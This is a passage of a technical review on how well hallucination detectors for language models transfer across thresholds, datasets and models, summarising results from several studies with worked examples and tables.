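*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automatic judges that decide whether a document supports a claim. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the balance between rejecting supported claims and accepting unsupported ones changed from dataset to dataset. For the two best judges, the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught differed by more than 20 percentage points on 7 of 14 datasets. On one dataset of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse rates and the same balanced accuracy. These differences matter to users who want to know how often a language model hallucinates, rather than which answers are wrong, because the balance of errors affects the estimated rate.

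In a second experiment, Godbole and Jia chose a threshold for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on one language model's output and applied it to the output of five others. They repeated this with each of the six models as the source, on four parts of RAGTruth. The table shows how many percentage points the estimated share of unsupported claims was from the true share, averaged over the five other models.

| Part of RAGTruth | Cutoff of 0.5 | Tuned for balanced accuracy | Tuned to match the error rate | Adjusted count |
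|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM news summaries | 3.9 | 14.8 | 1.9 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| Question answering | 14.4 | 20.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 19.3 | 6.0 | 26.9 |

Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four parts. This is expected if unsupported claims are rare, because balanced accuracy can then be high despite many false alarms.

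Tuning to match the error rate means choosing the threshold at which the share of claims flagged equals the share that are unsupported on the source, so that misses and false alarms cancel out. This improved every estimate, but it works best if the other models have similar error rates. Suppose a detector catches 64% of unsupported claims and flags 4% of supported ones. If 10% of claims are unsupported, it flags 10% of all claims, but if 30% are unsupported, it flags only 22%. Matching the error rate also doesn't show that individual verdicts are correct, since flagging a random 10% of claims would match the first rate too.

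The adjusted count keeps the cutoff and corrects the total instead, using the error rates measured on the source:

Estimated base rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Correcting the estimated error rate with the detector's true and false positive rates on a source model helped on question answering but made estimates worse on the other three parts. The correction did worst with GPT-3.5-turbo as the source, missing by an average of 65.6 points on the CNN/DM summaries. GPT-3.5-turbo made the fewest errors of the six models, which left few unsupported claims for estimating the true positive rate. For example, suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% flags 38% of claims. The correct estimate is that 30% of claims are unsupported. If the source had only ten unsupported claims and the detector happened to catch six, the measured true positive rate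 would be 60% and the estimate would rise to 45%. Godbole and Jia advise against using the model with the lowest error rate as the source.

These results concern total error rates, so they don't show which threshold would have had the best macro-F1 on the other models.

### Repairing the threshold

The next table gives the macro-F1 for several remedies on the earlier example, where scores follow N(0,1) and N(2,1). The "both" column combines a 10% base rate with 1.5 added to every score.

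| Threshold | 10% hallucinated | 1.5 added | Both | Worse ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Corrected for the new base rate | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Flags the same share as on the source (50%) | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Flags a share equal to the target base rate | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Target-best | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

**Correcting for a changed base rate** requires calibrated probabilities. The correction multiplies an answer's odds of hallucination by the ratio of the target's base-rate odds to the source's, where a base rate b has odds b / (1 − b). For example, an answer with a 0.6 probability of hallucination has odds of 1.5. If the base rate is 50% on the source and 10% on the target, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the answer's odds fall to 0.17 and its probability to 0.14. In the earlier example, this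 correction and the macro-F1 formula from the previous section move the threshold from 1 to about 1.75. The base rate is the only information they need about the target's labels.

The correction assumes that the distribution of scores within each class has not changed. It does not correct for a shift in the scores, and it can make the results worse if the user estimates the new base rate from the flagged share. With 1.5 added to every score, the transferred threshold flags 84% of the answers. The adjusted count, using the source's error rates, then gives a base rate of 100%, although the true rate is still 50%. A user who trusted that estimate would flag every answer. Plotting the scores could help distinguish a shift from a new base rate, because a shift moves both humps in the plot while a new base rate changes their relative size. However, real scores do not always form two clear humps.

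**Matching the flagged share** means setting the threshold so that it flags the same percentage of answers on the target as it did on the source, which requires only a batch of unlabelled target answers. Davidov and colleagues point out that the result depends only on how the answers are ranked, and they confirmed that squaring their probe's estimates or taking square roots left selective accuracy exactly the same. A shift common to all scores therefore doesn't change which answers are flagged.

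Flagging a fixed share of answers causes problems when the base rate changes. In the first column of the table, flagging 50% of answers when only 10% are hallucinated gives a lower macro-F1 than leaving the threshold alone. Flagging too few answers would be worse for the mathematics probe. If the probe withheld 13% of Phi-3-mini's answers on GSM8K, where 13% are wrong, and kept to that share on OlympiadBench, it could withhold at most 15% of the wrong answers there. Harder questions sometimes call for flagging a larger share of answers, which this method prevents.

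Setting the flagged share to the target's own base rate avoids the problem. It matches the target-best threshold to two decimals in every column, though it would not do so for every pair of score distributions or every measure. The base rate can be estimated from a random sample of 100 labelled answers, with a standard error of 3 percentage points if the true rate is 10%. However, this rule flags the same share of answers even if the scores have become meaningless, so a detector that has stopped working still produces the usual number of warnings.

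**Calibration by input attributes** is meant to prevent the shift. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) describes a pipeline that calibrates scores according to attributes of the input and the answer before applying a threshold. Suppose long answers score 1.5 higher than short ones whether or not they are true, and the source dataset consists mostly of short answers. A single threshold near 1 would have a macro-F1 of about 0.60 on a target dataset of long answers. Calibrating long and short answers separately would keep macro-F1 at 0.84.

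This works if the recorded attributes account for the shift and the source has enough labelled answers of each kind. It does not help if the shift comes from something absent from the source, such as a new language, or if long answers behave differently on the target than on the source.

Retuning the threshold on a few labeled answers from the new data makes the fewest assumptions. In the shifted example, a user could label ten correct and ten hallucinated answers and put the threshold midway between their average scores. This midpoint has a standard error of 0.22, and even if it were two standard errors too high, macro-F1 would be 0.82, compared with 0.60 at the old threshold.

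Sadhu and colleagues tested retuning the threshold on several existing detectors, most of them guard models (language models trained to screen text for harmful content). The table shows F1, with violations as the positive class, at the original threshold and after retuning on either ten labelled pairs or all available labels.

| Detector | Original | Ten pairs | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their activation probe | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.895 |
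| Language model as judge | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |

The guard models' original thresholds were so high for this task that they flagged few violations, and ten pairs were enough for a large gain. The first two detectors already had good thresholds, and retuning them on ten pairs did slight harm because it replaced a sound threshold with a noisy one. (Another table in the paper gives the all-labels figures under a ten-pair heading, which makes small samples look better than they were.)

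The gains are less impressive when compared with flagging every case, which would give an F1 of 0.67 because half the cases are violations. Even with all the labels, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 remain below that score.

Retuning also requires more labelling when hallucinations are rare. About 2.5% of *HalluScan*'s ARC-Challenge answers are hallucinated, so a user would have to label about 400 random answers to find ten hallucinated ones. Labelling only the highest-scoring answers would find them faster, but it would miss hallucinations with low scores and so overstate recall.

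Checking how well a detector orders answers takes more labels than moving its threshold. With ten answers in each class, an AUC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the user could easily mistake the detector in the last column for one with an AUC of 0.92. With 100 answers in each class, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

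## Testing a detector on question-answering datasets it was not trained on

A new threshold helps only if the detector still tends to rank hallucinated answers above correct ones on the new data. To check this, researchers train a detector on one question-answering dataset and compute its AUC on another. They usually keep the same language model, so only the questions and the way of answering them change.

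### Three designs

The most complete test is a transfer matrix, in which the researcher trains one detector on each of *k* datasets and tests every detector on all *k*. The *k* results on the diagonal are in-distribution and the other k(k − 1) measure transfer, so ten datasets give 90 transfer results. The matrix covers both directions for each pair of datasets, which matters because detectors may transfer from trivia to mathematics but not from mathematics to trivia.

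Training a detector on one dataset and testing it on many fills in a single row of the matrix of training and test datasets. This takes less work than filling in the whole matrix, and it resembles the situation of a developer who has labels from only one benchmark, but training on a different dataset might have given quite different results.

In a leave-one-out test, the researcher trains the detector on every dataset except one and tests it on the one left out. This most closely matches what a developer does when using all the available labelled answers before releasing a detector. The training data are more varied than in a matrix, but usually also larger, so either variety or size could explain an improvement.

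### What changes along with the dataset

Question-answering datasets differ in format as well as subject, and OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, separates them by format. ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice, TriviaQA requires a short answer from memory, and SQuAD supplies a passage that may or may not contain the answer. HotpotQA requires facts from more than one document, and CoQA's questions are part of a conversation.

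Question-answering datasets tend to differ in several ways at once. Moving from TriviaQA to ARC-Challenge changes the subject from trivia to school science, the answer format from a written phrase to a choice among options, and the way answers are marked. The base rate probably changes too. If AUC then falls from 0.85 to 0.60, we cannot tell from this result alone which of these changes caused the drop.

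Changing one part of a test, such as whether the model is given a passage, can also change how often it hallucinates. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HaluNet*, ran SQuAD questions with and without the passage. Llama-3-8B hallucinated 82.4% of its answers without the passage and 17.1% with it. The kind of mistake probably changes too, since a model without the passage has to rely on memory, while a model with it can misread the text.

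### Two comparisons for every result

A transferred AUC needs to be compared with the AUC of a detector trained on the target. Comparing it with the same detector's AUC on its source can mislead, because some datasets are easier than others. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, provide an example. They trained linear probes on the activations of medical language models and of the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, a probe trained on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, gave these results on two other datasets:

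| Target | Transferred AUC | Same probe on MedMCQA | Probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE (medical board exams) | 0.762 | 0.859 | 0.785 |
| PubMedQA-artificial (automatically generated research questions) | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.974 |

The probe scores 0.097 lower on the board exams than on its source dataset, but hardly any lower on PubMedQA. Compared with the score achievable on each target dataset, it is only 0.023 lower on the board exams but 0.118 lower on PubMedQA.

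The other comparison is with a score that needs no training, such as the probability the model gave to its own answer. Suppose a transferred probe has an AUC of 0.75 on the target dataset. If token probabilities reach only 0.60 and a probe trained on the target reaches 0.77, training on source labels works nearly as well as training on target labels. If token probabilities also reach 0.75, training on source labels gives no improvement in AUC over the untrained score, even though the probe is far above chance.

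### Detectors that recognize the task

Before any transfer test, a researcher can check whether a detector's score on its own dataset reflects hallucination at all. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* did so for RAGTruth with a rule that never looks at the answer. The rule flags every business description and nothing else. For LLaMA-2 7B, the paper's precision figures imply the following test set:

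| Task | Hallucinated | Correct | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 | 27 | flag |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | do not flag |
| News summaries | 51 | 99 | do not flag |

The rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and flags 27 of the 224 correct ones (12%), so its AUC is (0.544 + 1 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712. SAPLMA's AUC was lower, at 0.704. ReDeEP, which compares a model's use of a document with its use of stored knowledge, had an AUC of 0.733 when scoring tokens and 0.746 when scoring chunks of text. The paper does not report macro-F1, but its figures give 0.70 for the rule and 0.71 for the token version of ReDeEP.

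The pooling effect described earlier also appears in this published benchmark. ReDeEP's overall AUC was 0.733, but within the separate tasks it was only 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, where it tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones. A probe can easily identify the task because the prompts for business descriptions contain structured data in JSON format. A linear probe trained to recognize those prompts from LLaMA-2 7B's activations had an AUC of 1.0.

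The same check makes the medical probes look weaker. Vankadaru and colleagues report AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86 on their four datasets combined. Two are exams, on which the models often fail, and two are parts of PubMedQA, on which they fail less often. The middle column below, calculated from their counts rather than taken from their paper, gives the AUC of a rule that flags every exam question and no PubMedQA question.

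| Language model | Rule | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.86 |

PMC-LLaMA's probe predicts hallucinations barely better than the kind of question alone would. Its AUC is 0.60 when it is trained and tested only on MedMCQA. Llama's probe reaches 0.86 on MedMCQA alone, so it detects more than the kind of question.

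A detector that has learned such a rule has learned little that helps on other datasets. If a new dataset contains only one kind of question, the rule labels every answer the same way.

### From RAGTruth to Dolly and SQuAD

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* then tests how well detectors transfer between datasets. ReDeEP has no trained weights, but researchers tune its settings. On Dolly, another collection of answers based on supplied documents, its AUC with LLaMA-3 8B was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, the drop was smaller, from 0.754 with settings tuned on RAGTruth to 0.723 with settings tuned on Dolly. The recall and F1 figures for Dolly are consistent with a test set containing only 38 hallucinated answers. If so, an AUC near 0.5 would have a standard error of at least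 0.05, so the size of the drop on Dolly is uncertain.

In the main transfer test, detectors are trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD. The table shows AUCs for LLaMA-2 7B. A random forest combines many decision trees. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

| Detector | Trained or tuned on SQuAD | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth |
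|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | – | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |

The linear probe, the random forest and the autoencoder classifier lose nearly all of their advantage over chance. ReDeEP does not get worse, because it was barely better than chance on SQuAD. The paper also evaluates the probe and the random forest in reverse, from SQuAD to RAGTruth, and their overall AUCs are between 0.45 and 0.54 for the two LLaMA models tested.

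The paper concludes that every method is no better than random outside its training distribution. Its figures support this less firmly for the linear probe than for the autoencoder classifier. The AUCs for the linear probe, the random forest and the autoencoder classifier appear to be computed from yes-or-no flags instead of scores, as in the logistic-regression row discussed earlier. A badly placed threshold can push such an AUC to 0.5 even if the scores still rank hallucinated answers above correct ones. The linear probe's macro-F1 on SQuAD was 0.33, which suggests that it put most answers on one side of its threshold, so its scores may rank answers better than its AUC of 0.514 implies. The autoencoder classifier flagged 53% of hallucinated answers and 56% of correct ones, so it did not separate the classes even with a threshold near the middle of its scores.

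Unlike most transfer studies, the paper reports precision, recall and F1 at the transferred threshold, so readers can check the verdicts as well as the AUC. SAPLMA flagged nearly every SQuAD answer. ReDeEP's recall was 97% when it was tuned on SQuAD and 71% when it was tuned on RAGTruth. Its AUC was the same to four decimals, so evidently the tuning changed only the threshold and not the ordering of the answers.

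For future work, the paper recommends precisely defining the hallucination to be detected, as well as testing on a second dataset. Researchers should then compare a detector with simple linear probes and with naive rules based on features of the training set, such as the task type. If they claim to have found an internal representation of truth, they should check that it behaves logically, for example that it reverses when a statement is negated. They should also try to locate the wrong part of an answer, which RAGTruth's labels allow. The paper also recommends reporting results for each task separately and studying narrower problems, such as whether a model has learned about a given person or place.

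These rules are sensible, and the comparison with a naive rule takes almost no effort. But they do not require a comparison with an untrained score on the target dataset, so a detector could pass all of them and still do worse than token probabilities.

### How much token probabilities explain

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had already made that comparison in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They built a transfer matrix from ten datasets, including TriviaQA, mathematics problems, film-review sentiment and tests of common-sense reasoning. Their probes read the activations at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The probes worked well in-distribution, with AUCs of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on the mathematics problems for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

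Orgad and colleagues found that few transferred probes had a higher AUC than an untrained score on the same target dataset, although most had AUCs above 0.5. The untrained score is the lowest logit (the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability) among the answer's own tokens. On TriviaQA, it had an AUC of 0.75. A transferred AUC above 0.5 is therefore not enough to show that a probe has learned a general signal of truthfulness.

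Their design favored the probes because they chose the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset and counted an AUC of 0.30 as 0.70 in case the signal had reversed. Both choices use target labels that a real user would not have. The probes still rarely beat the untrained score, so the negative result is stronger than it would seem from the matrix alone.

A probe and a token-probability score with equal AUCs may still detect different hallucinations, in which case a combined score would beat both. The difference in AUC shows only that, for most pairs of datasets, a user who had to choose one score would gain little from the transferred probe.

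The exceptions were datasets that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all require recalling facts, and among three tests of common-sense reasoning. Success was easier to achieve on the common-sense tests because the untrained score was weak there. On Winobias, one of the three, that score had an AUC of 0.53 with Mistral, so a probe with an AUC of 0.60 would have counted as a success. Probes also transferred from TriviaQA to mathematics but not the reverse, and Orgad and colleagues have no explanation for this. They report only AUC, not verdicts at a transferred threshold.

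### Subject or answer format

If detectors transfer between similar datasets, we still need to know which kinds of similarity matter. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested six subject areas with five language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi measured each neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by the size of its output weights. They then fitted logistic regression classifiers with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so each classifier used only its own small group of neurons.

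The table gives the average AUC over the five models. Rows are training datasets and columns are test datasets.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (free text) | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal (5 options) | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial (3 classes) | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
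| Science (4 options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral (2 classes) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code (2 classes) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The average AUC is 0.783 when a detector is tested on the dataset it was trained on and 0.563 when it is tested on a different one. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28% of discriminative power. An uninformative detector has an AUC of 0.5, so it is more accurate to measure the advantage over chance, which fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%.

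Law and science are the clear exception, with AUCs of about 0.7 in both directions. With Mistral-7B, the AUC was 0.873 from law to science and 0.845 from science to law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects rely on structured logical reasoning. But these are also the only two datasets in which the model chooses among several written answers, so the classifiers might have learned something specific to multiple choice, such as how evenly the model divides its probability among the options. On free-text general questions, Mistral's legal and science classifiers had AUCs of only 0.351 and 0.393, which fits this explanation. Classifiers also fail to transfer between the moral and code datasets, which share a two-class format, but this is weak evidence against the format explanation because even a classifier trained on code barely detects errors in code.

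Some AUCs are far below 0.5, which means the detector does worse than chance. With Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that the same neurons play opposite roles in the two subjects. Answer bias could also explain it. If a model answers "yes" too often in the training dataset and "no" too often in the test dataset, a classifier that has only learned to recognize "yes" will usually give correct answers the higher scores in the test dataset.

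Each result is based on 26 to 264 test answers, and some are unstable. For Llama-3.1-8B on financial text, the in-distribution AUC is 0.890 in the transfer matrix but 0.662 in a robustness check, where the upper limit of the 95% interval is 0.777. The overall gap appears in all five models and is unlikely to be noise, but individual cells in the matrix are unreliable. The study reports only AUC and includes no untrained baseline, so it is unclear whether an AUC of 0.563 is better or worse than a user could get without labels.

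The datasets in the medical matrices all share the same broad subject. The next table shows the average AUC for each type of transfer, based on the results in Vankadaru and colleagues. "Exams" refers to MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and "PubMedQA" includes both an expert-labelled part and an automatically generated one.

| Language model | Same dataset | Exam to other exam | PubMedQA to other part | Exams to PubMedQA | PubMedQA to exams |
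|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A shared subject was not enough for probes to transfer between datasets. Probes trained on PubMedQA performed at chance on exam questions for three of the four models, although both kinds of question are about medicine. Probes trained on one part of PubMedQA and tested on the other did much better, except with PMC-LLaMA.

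A shared format did not guarantee transfer either. The two exam datasets are similar in subject and style, and Llama's probe transferred between them with little loss, but Meditron's and PMC-LLaMA's did not. For those two models, even probes trained on the target exam had AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.61, so there was little signal to transfer. This study also reports only AUC for transfer. It gives precision at several recall levels only for probes tested on the mixture of datasets they were trained on.

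### More sources or a different signal

Training on several datasets might keep a detector from learning patterns specific to one of them. Tong and colleagues tested this with HaluNet, a small network that combines token probabilities, the entropy of the model's predictions and hidden activations into one score. They used SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions without supplied passages. For each target dataset, they compared training on the target, on the better of the other two datasets, and on all sources together. They also compared HaluNet with two untrained methods, SelfCheckGPT and a measure of how widely sampled answers differ in meaning.

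With Llama-3-8B, the detector trained on all sources beat the one trained only on the target dataset, on all three datasets. With Qwen3-14B, it did so on SQuAD and Natural Questions, and the two were nearly level on TriviaQA. The name "all-source" suggests that the pool included the target's own training questions. If so, the results show that adding other datasets to the target's labels can help, but without a leave-one-out test they don't show that other datasets can replace those labels. The pool was probably also larger than any one dataset, so the gain may come from more training data rather than more varied data.

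Training on a single source dataset tests transfer more directly, and the results were uneven. A detector trained on TriviaQA did reasonably well on SQuAD with Llama but poorly with Qwen. Reporting only the better of the two sources also overstates the method's performance, because a user without target labels could not know which source to choose. SelfCheckGPT, which needs no training, was competitive on SQuAD with Qwen.

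Besides AUC, Tong and colleagues report accuracy after discarding the highest-scoring half of the answers. This is closer than AUC to testing a decision about which answers to keep, but the cut is a fixed share of the target's answers, not a threshold from the source, so a shift in scores would not change the result. Discarding half also suits some datasets poorly. Llama answers only 17.6% of SQuAD questions correctly without the passage, so even with a perfect ordering, only 35% of the retained answers would be correct.

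In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) change the detector's signal instead of its training data. They continue the conversation after the model's answer with simulated turns and track how the model's uncertainty changes from turn to turn. They find that, across domains, uncertainty fluctuates more after a hallucinated answer than after a factual one. Their SpikeScore measures how abrupt these fluctuations are. They train on a single domain, test on related ones, and report that SpikeScore transfers better than both standard detectors and methods designed for transfer.

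There is good reason to expect this transfer, because a probe's weights are tied to the activations it was trained on, whereas a jump in uncertainty can be defined in the same way for law and trivia. Measuring the jump requires several extra turns of generation for each answer. The claim is about how well the ordering of the scores separates the two classes, so the threshold would still need to be checked on each new domain. Transfer between "related" domains is also easier than transfer from exam questions to PubMedQA.

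OpenHalDet covers more ground than any of these studies, with 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Li and colleagues apply one protocol to all the datasets so that detectors can be compared fairly across tasks and language models, which is a different aim from testing transfer. A supervised detector's good average does not by itself show that training it on one dataset is enough for the others. Li and colleagues find that the ranking of methods depends on the task and the language model, and that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable result but does not make it reliable. For work on transfer, the benchmark is most useful as a source of scores for detectors that need no training. Its main measure is AUC, so a researcher could compare a transferred probe's AUC with that of semantic entropy on the same dataset.

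### Partial transfer and total failure

Partial transfer occurs mainly between datasets that involve the same kind of task. These tasks were recalling facts in Orgad and colleagues, choosing among written options in law and science, and answering research questions in the two parts of PubMedQA. Transfer also requires a language model whose errors are detectable on the target dataset. Under the best conditions, the loss can be small. For example, Llama's probe trained on MedQA-USMLE had an AUC of 0.821 on MedMCQA, compared with 0.859 for a probe trained on MedMCQA.

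AUCs near 0.5 occur mostly when the training and target datasets differ more, such as when a detector trained on PubMedQA is tested on exams, or one trained on a mixture of summaries, business descriptions and questions is tested on SQuAD. They also occur when there is little to detect in the target dataset, as with code. In that case, the low AUC reflects the target more than poor transfer, which is another reason to report the AUC of a detector trained on the target dataset alongside it.

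Similarity between datasets is still a loose guide to transfer, because researchers usually judge it after seeing the results. A stricter test would change one feature at a time. With SQuAD, the same model could answer the same questions with and without the passage, which would show how much a detector's performance drops when only the evidence changes. Another test could convert free-text questions to multiple choice while keeping the subject the same. If the probes trained on law and science questions failed on free-text versions of those questions, their shared format would better explain why they transfer to each other.

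## Testing a detector on other language models

Most of the tests in the previous section changed the questions but kept the same language model. When a company replaces the model behind its product, the questions stay the same, but a detector fitted on the old model's answers may not work on the new model's.

Researchers use "generalization across models" for at least four different results. Suppose a developer has fitted a probe on Llama's activations and wants to check Mistral's answers. She could label some of those answers and fit a new probe on Mistral by the same method. She could apply the Llama probe to Mistral's activations. She could run Llama on Mistral's answers and apply the probe to Llama's activations, using Llama as an observer model. If her detector used token probabilities instead of activations, she could apply it to Mistral's probabilities.

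| Approach | Needed from the new model | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the method | Activations and labelled answers | The method works on more than one model |
| Move the fitted weights | Activations | Both models encode the signal in the same way |
| Have an observer read the text | Answers only | The errors are recognizable from the text |
| Reuse a detector of output probabilities | Token probabilities | Wrong answers have similar probability patterns in both models |

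### Refitting the same method

Lee and colleagues fitted their linear probe separately on three language models. The table shows the AUC for each combination of model and dataset.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| FaithDial | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.957 |

On each dataset, the three models' scores differ by at most 0.006. The signal also has a similar form in all of them. Lee and colleagues' "mean shift" is the average activation for hallucinated answers minus the average for correct ones. Scoring answers only by their position along this direction gives an average AUC of 0.834, and removing the direction from the activations lowers the AUC to 0.499. The best layer to probe was the 14th in Llama, the 16th in Mistral and the 18th in Qwen.

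These results show that a developer can expect the method to work on another model of about this size if she has labels for that model, but not that Llama's direction works in Mistral.

The close agreement is also partly due to all three models reading the same supplied answers, which made the errors and the base rate identical. In the medical study by Vankadaru and colleagues, each model wrote its own answers, and the average AUC of refitted probes differed by almost 0.2 between models. Those models also differ more in quality, which may explain part of the contrast.

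### Applying the weights to another model's activations

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), the group that developed SpikeScore, ran a pilot to test whether a probe's weights can be reused on another model. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, whose activations have the same length, so a probe fitted on one model runs on the others without conversion. The questions came from seven benchmarks covering trivia, conversation, mathematics, code and tool use. For each model, they fitted three detectors, including SAPLMA and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy, on 20% of the data and tested them on the rest.

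Each of the three detectors performed well on the model it was developed on but close to chance on the other two. All questions came from the same pool, so a change of dataset cannot explain the drop.

A likely reason that probes transfer poorly between models is that training starts from random weights, so the direction in a model's activations that separates hallucinated from correct answers can end up anywhere. In 4,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.90 on the model it was trained on, and activations vary equally in all directions. If the second model's direction had that cosine with the first's, the probe's AUC on the second model would be about 0.51.

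The models' activations are weakly related. For each of 5,000 questions with answers, Deng and colleagues found the ten others with the most similar activations in one model and compared them with the ten found in another. Between 3% and 11% of these neighbours matched, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. The comparison works even if the two models don't share coordinates, so the low overlap suggests that rotating one model's activations to fit the other's would not be enough to align them. But each model wrote its own answers, which probably also reduced the overlap.

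Their detector, CHORD, relies less on coordinates. It cuts the activations into pieces, one for each combination of layer, token and block of units, and learns from the pieces' contents and the distances and similarities between them. Training repeatedly sets aside one source model and favours changes to the detector that also help on that model.

In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues trained detectors on two of the three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested them on the third. In a separate experiment, they kept the model the same and held out one benchmark. The table gives average AUCs. InterrogateLLM, the best baseline in the main experiment, needs no training.

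| Detector | New model family | Same model, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.804 | 0.780 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Four ordinary trained detectors | 0.498–0.518 | 0.637–0.680 |

The ordinary detectors keep some of their signal when only the benchmark changes but lose nearly all of it when the model family changes. Deng and colleagues note that the two experiments also used different training data, so the comparison supports their explanation without proving it. InterrogateLLM, which needs no labels, would have done better in both cases.

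CHORD had the highest AUC in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark, so trained weights can transfer between models if the detector is designed for it. Its advantage depends on both parts of the design. Average AUC falls to 0.708 without the attention mechanism that uses relations between pieces and to 0.727 without the special training procedure, both close to InterrogateLLM's 0.715. CHORD also requires access to the new model's activations, so it cannot check a closed model. A transferred threshold would still need a separate test, because AUC does not measure performance at a particular threshold.

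### Reading another model's text

With an observer model, a detector doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled these details using web searches, and each detail's score is the highest score of any token in it. In this test, Obeso and colleagues also trained small adapters inside each language model along with the probe.

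Each detector's AUC on text written by the other four models was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. These tests changed the model that wrote the text, whereas the CHORD pilot, where probes failed on other models, changed the model that supplied the activations. If Llama reads an answer written by Mistral, the Llama probe still receives Llama's activations. In the pilot, the Llama-3.1 probe received Ministral's activations, whose coordinates have different meanings. Both results could therefore hold for the same pair of models. Running both tests on the same answers would test this, since the studies also differ in their labels, kind of text and use of adapters.

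A detector reading another model's output has only the text and its own knowledge, so it cannot tell how uncertain the other model was. Obeso and colleagues found that all five detectors did worse on text from larger models, and suggest that a small model may not know enough to recognize some of the correct details in it. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's text, which fits this explanation, but their adapters also had more trainable parameters, which may have helped.

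Labelled text from one model can also be used to train a detector built on another. A detector built on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled text from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own, with AUCs within 0.02 of each other. A developer who changes models might therefore have the new model read the old labelled text and refit the detector on that, which costs much less than labelling new answers. This result comes from one detector model and one other source of text.

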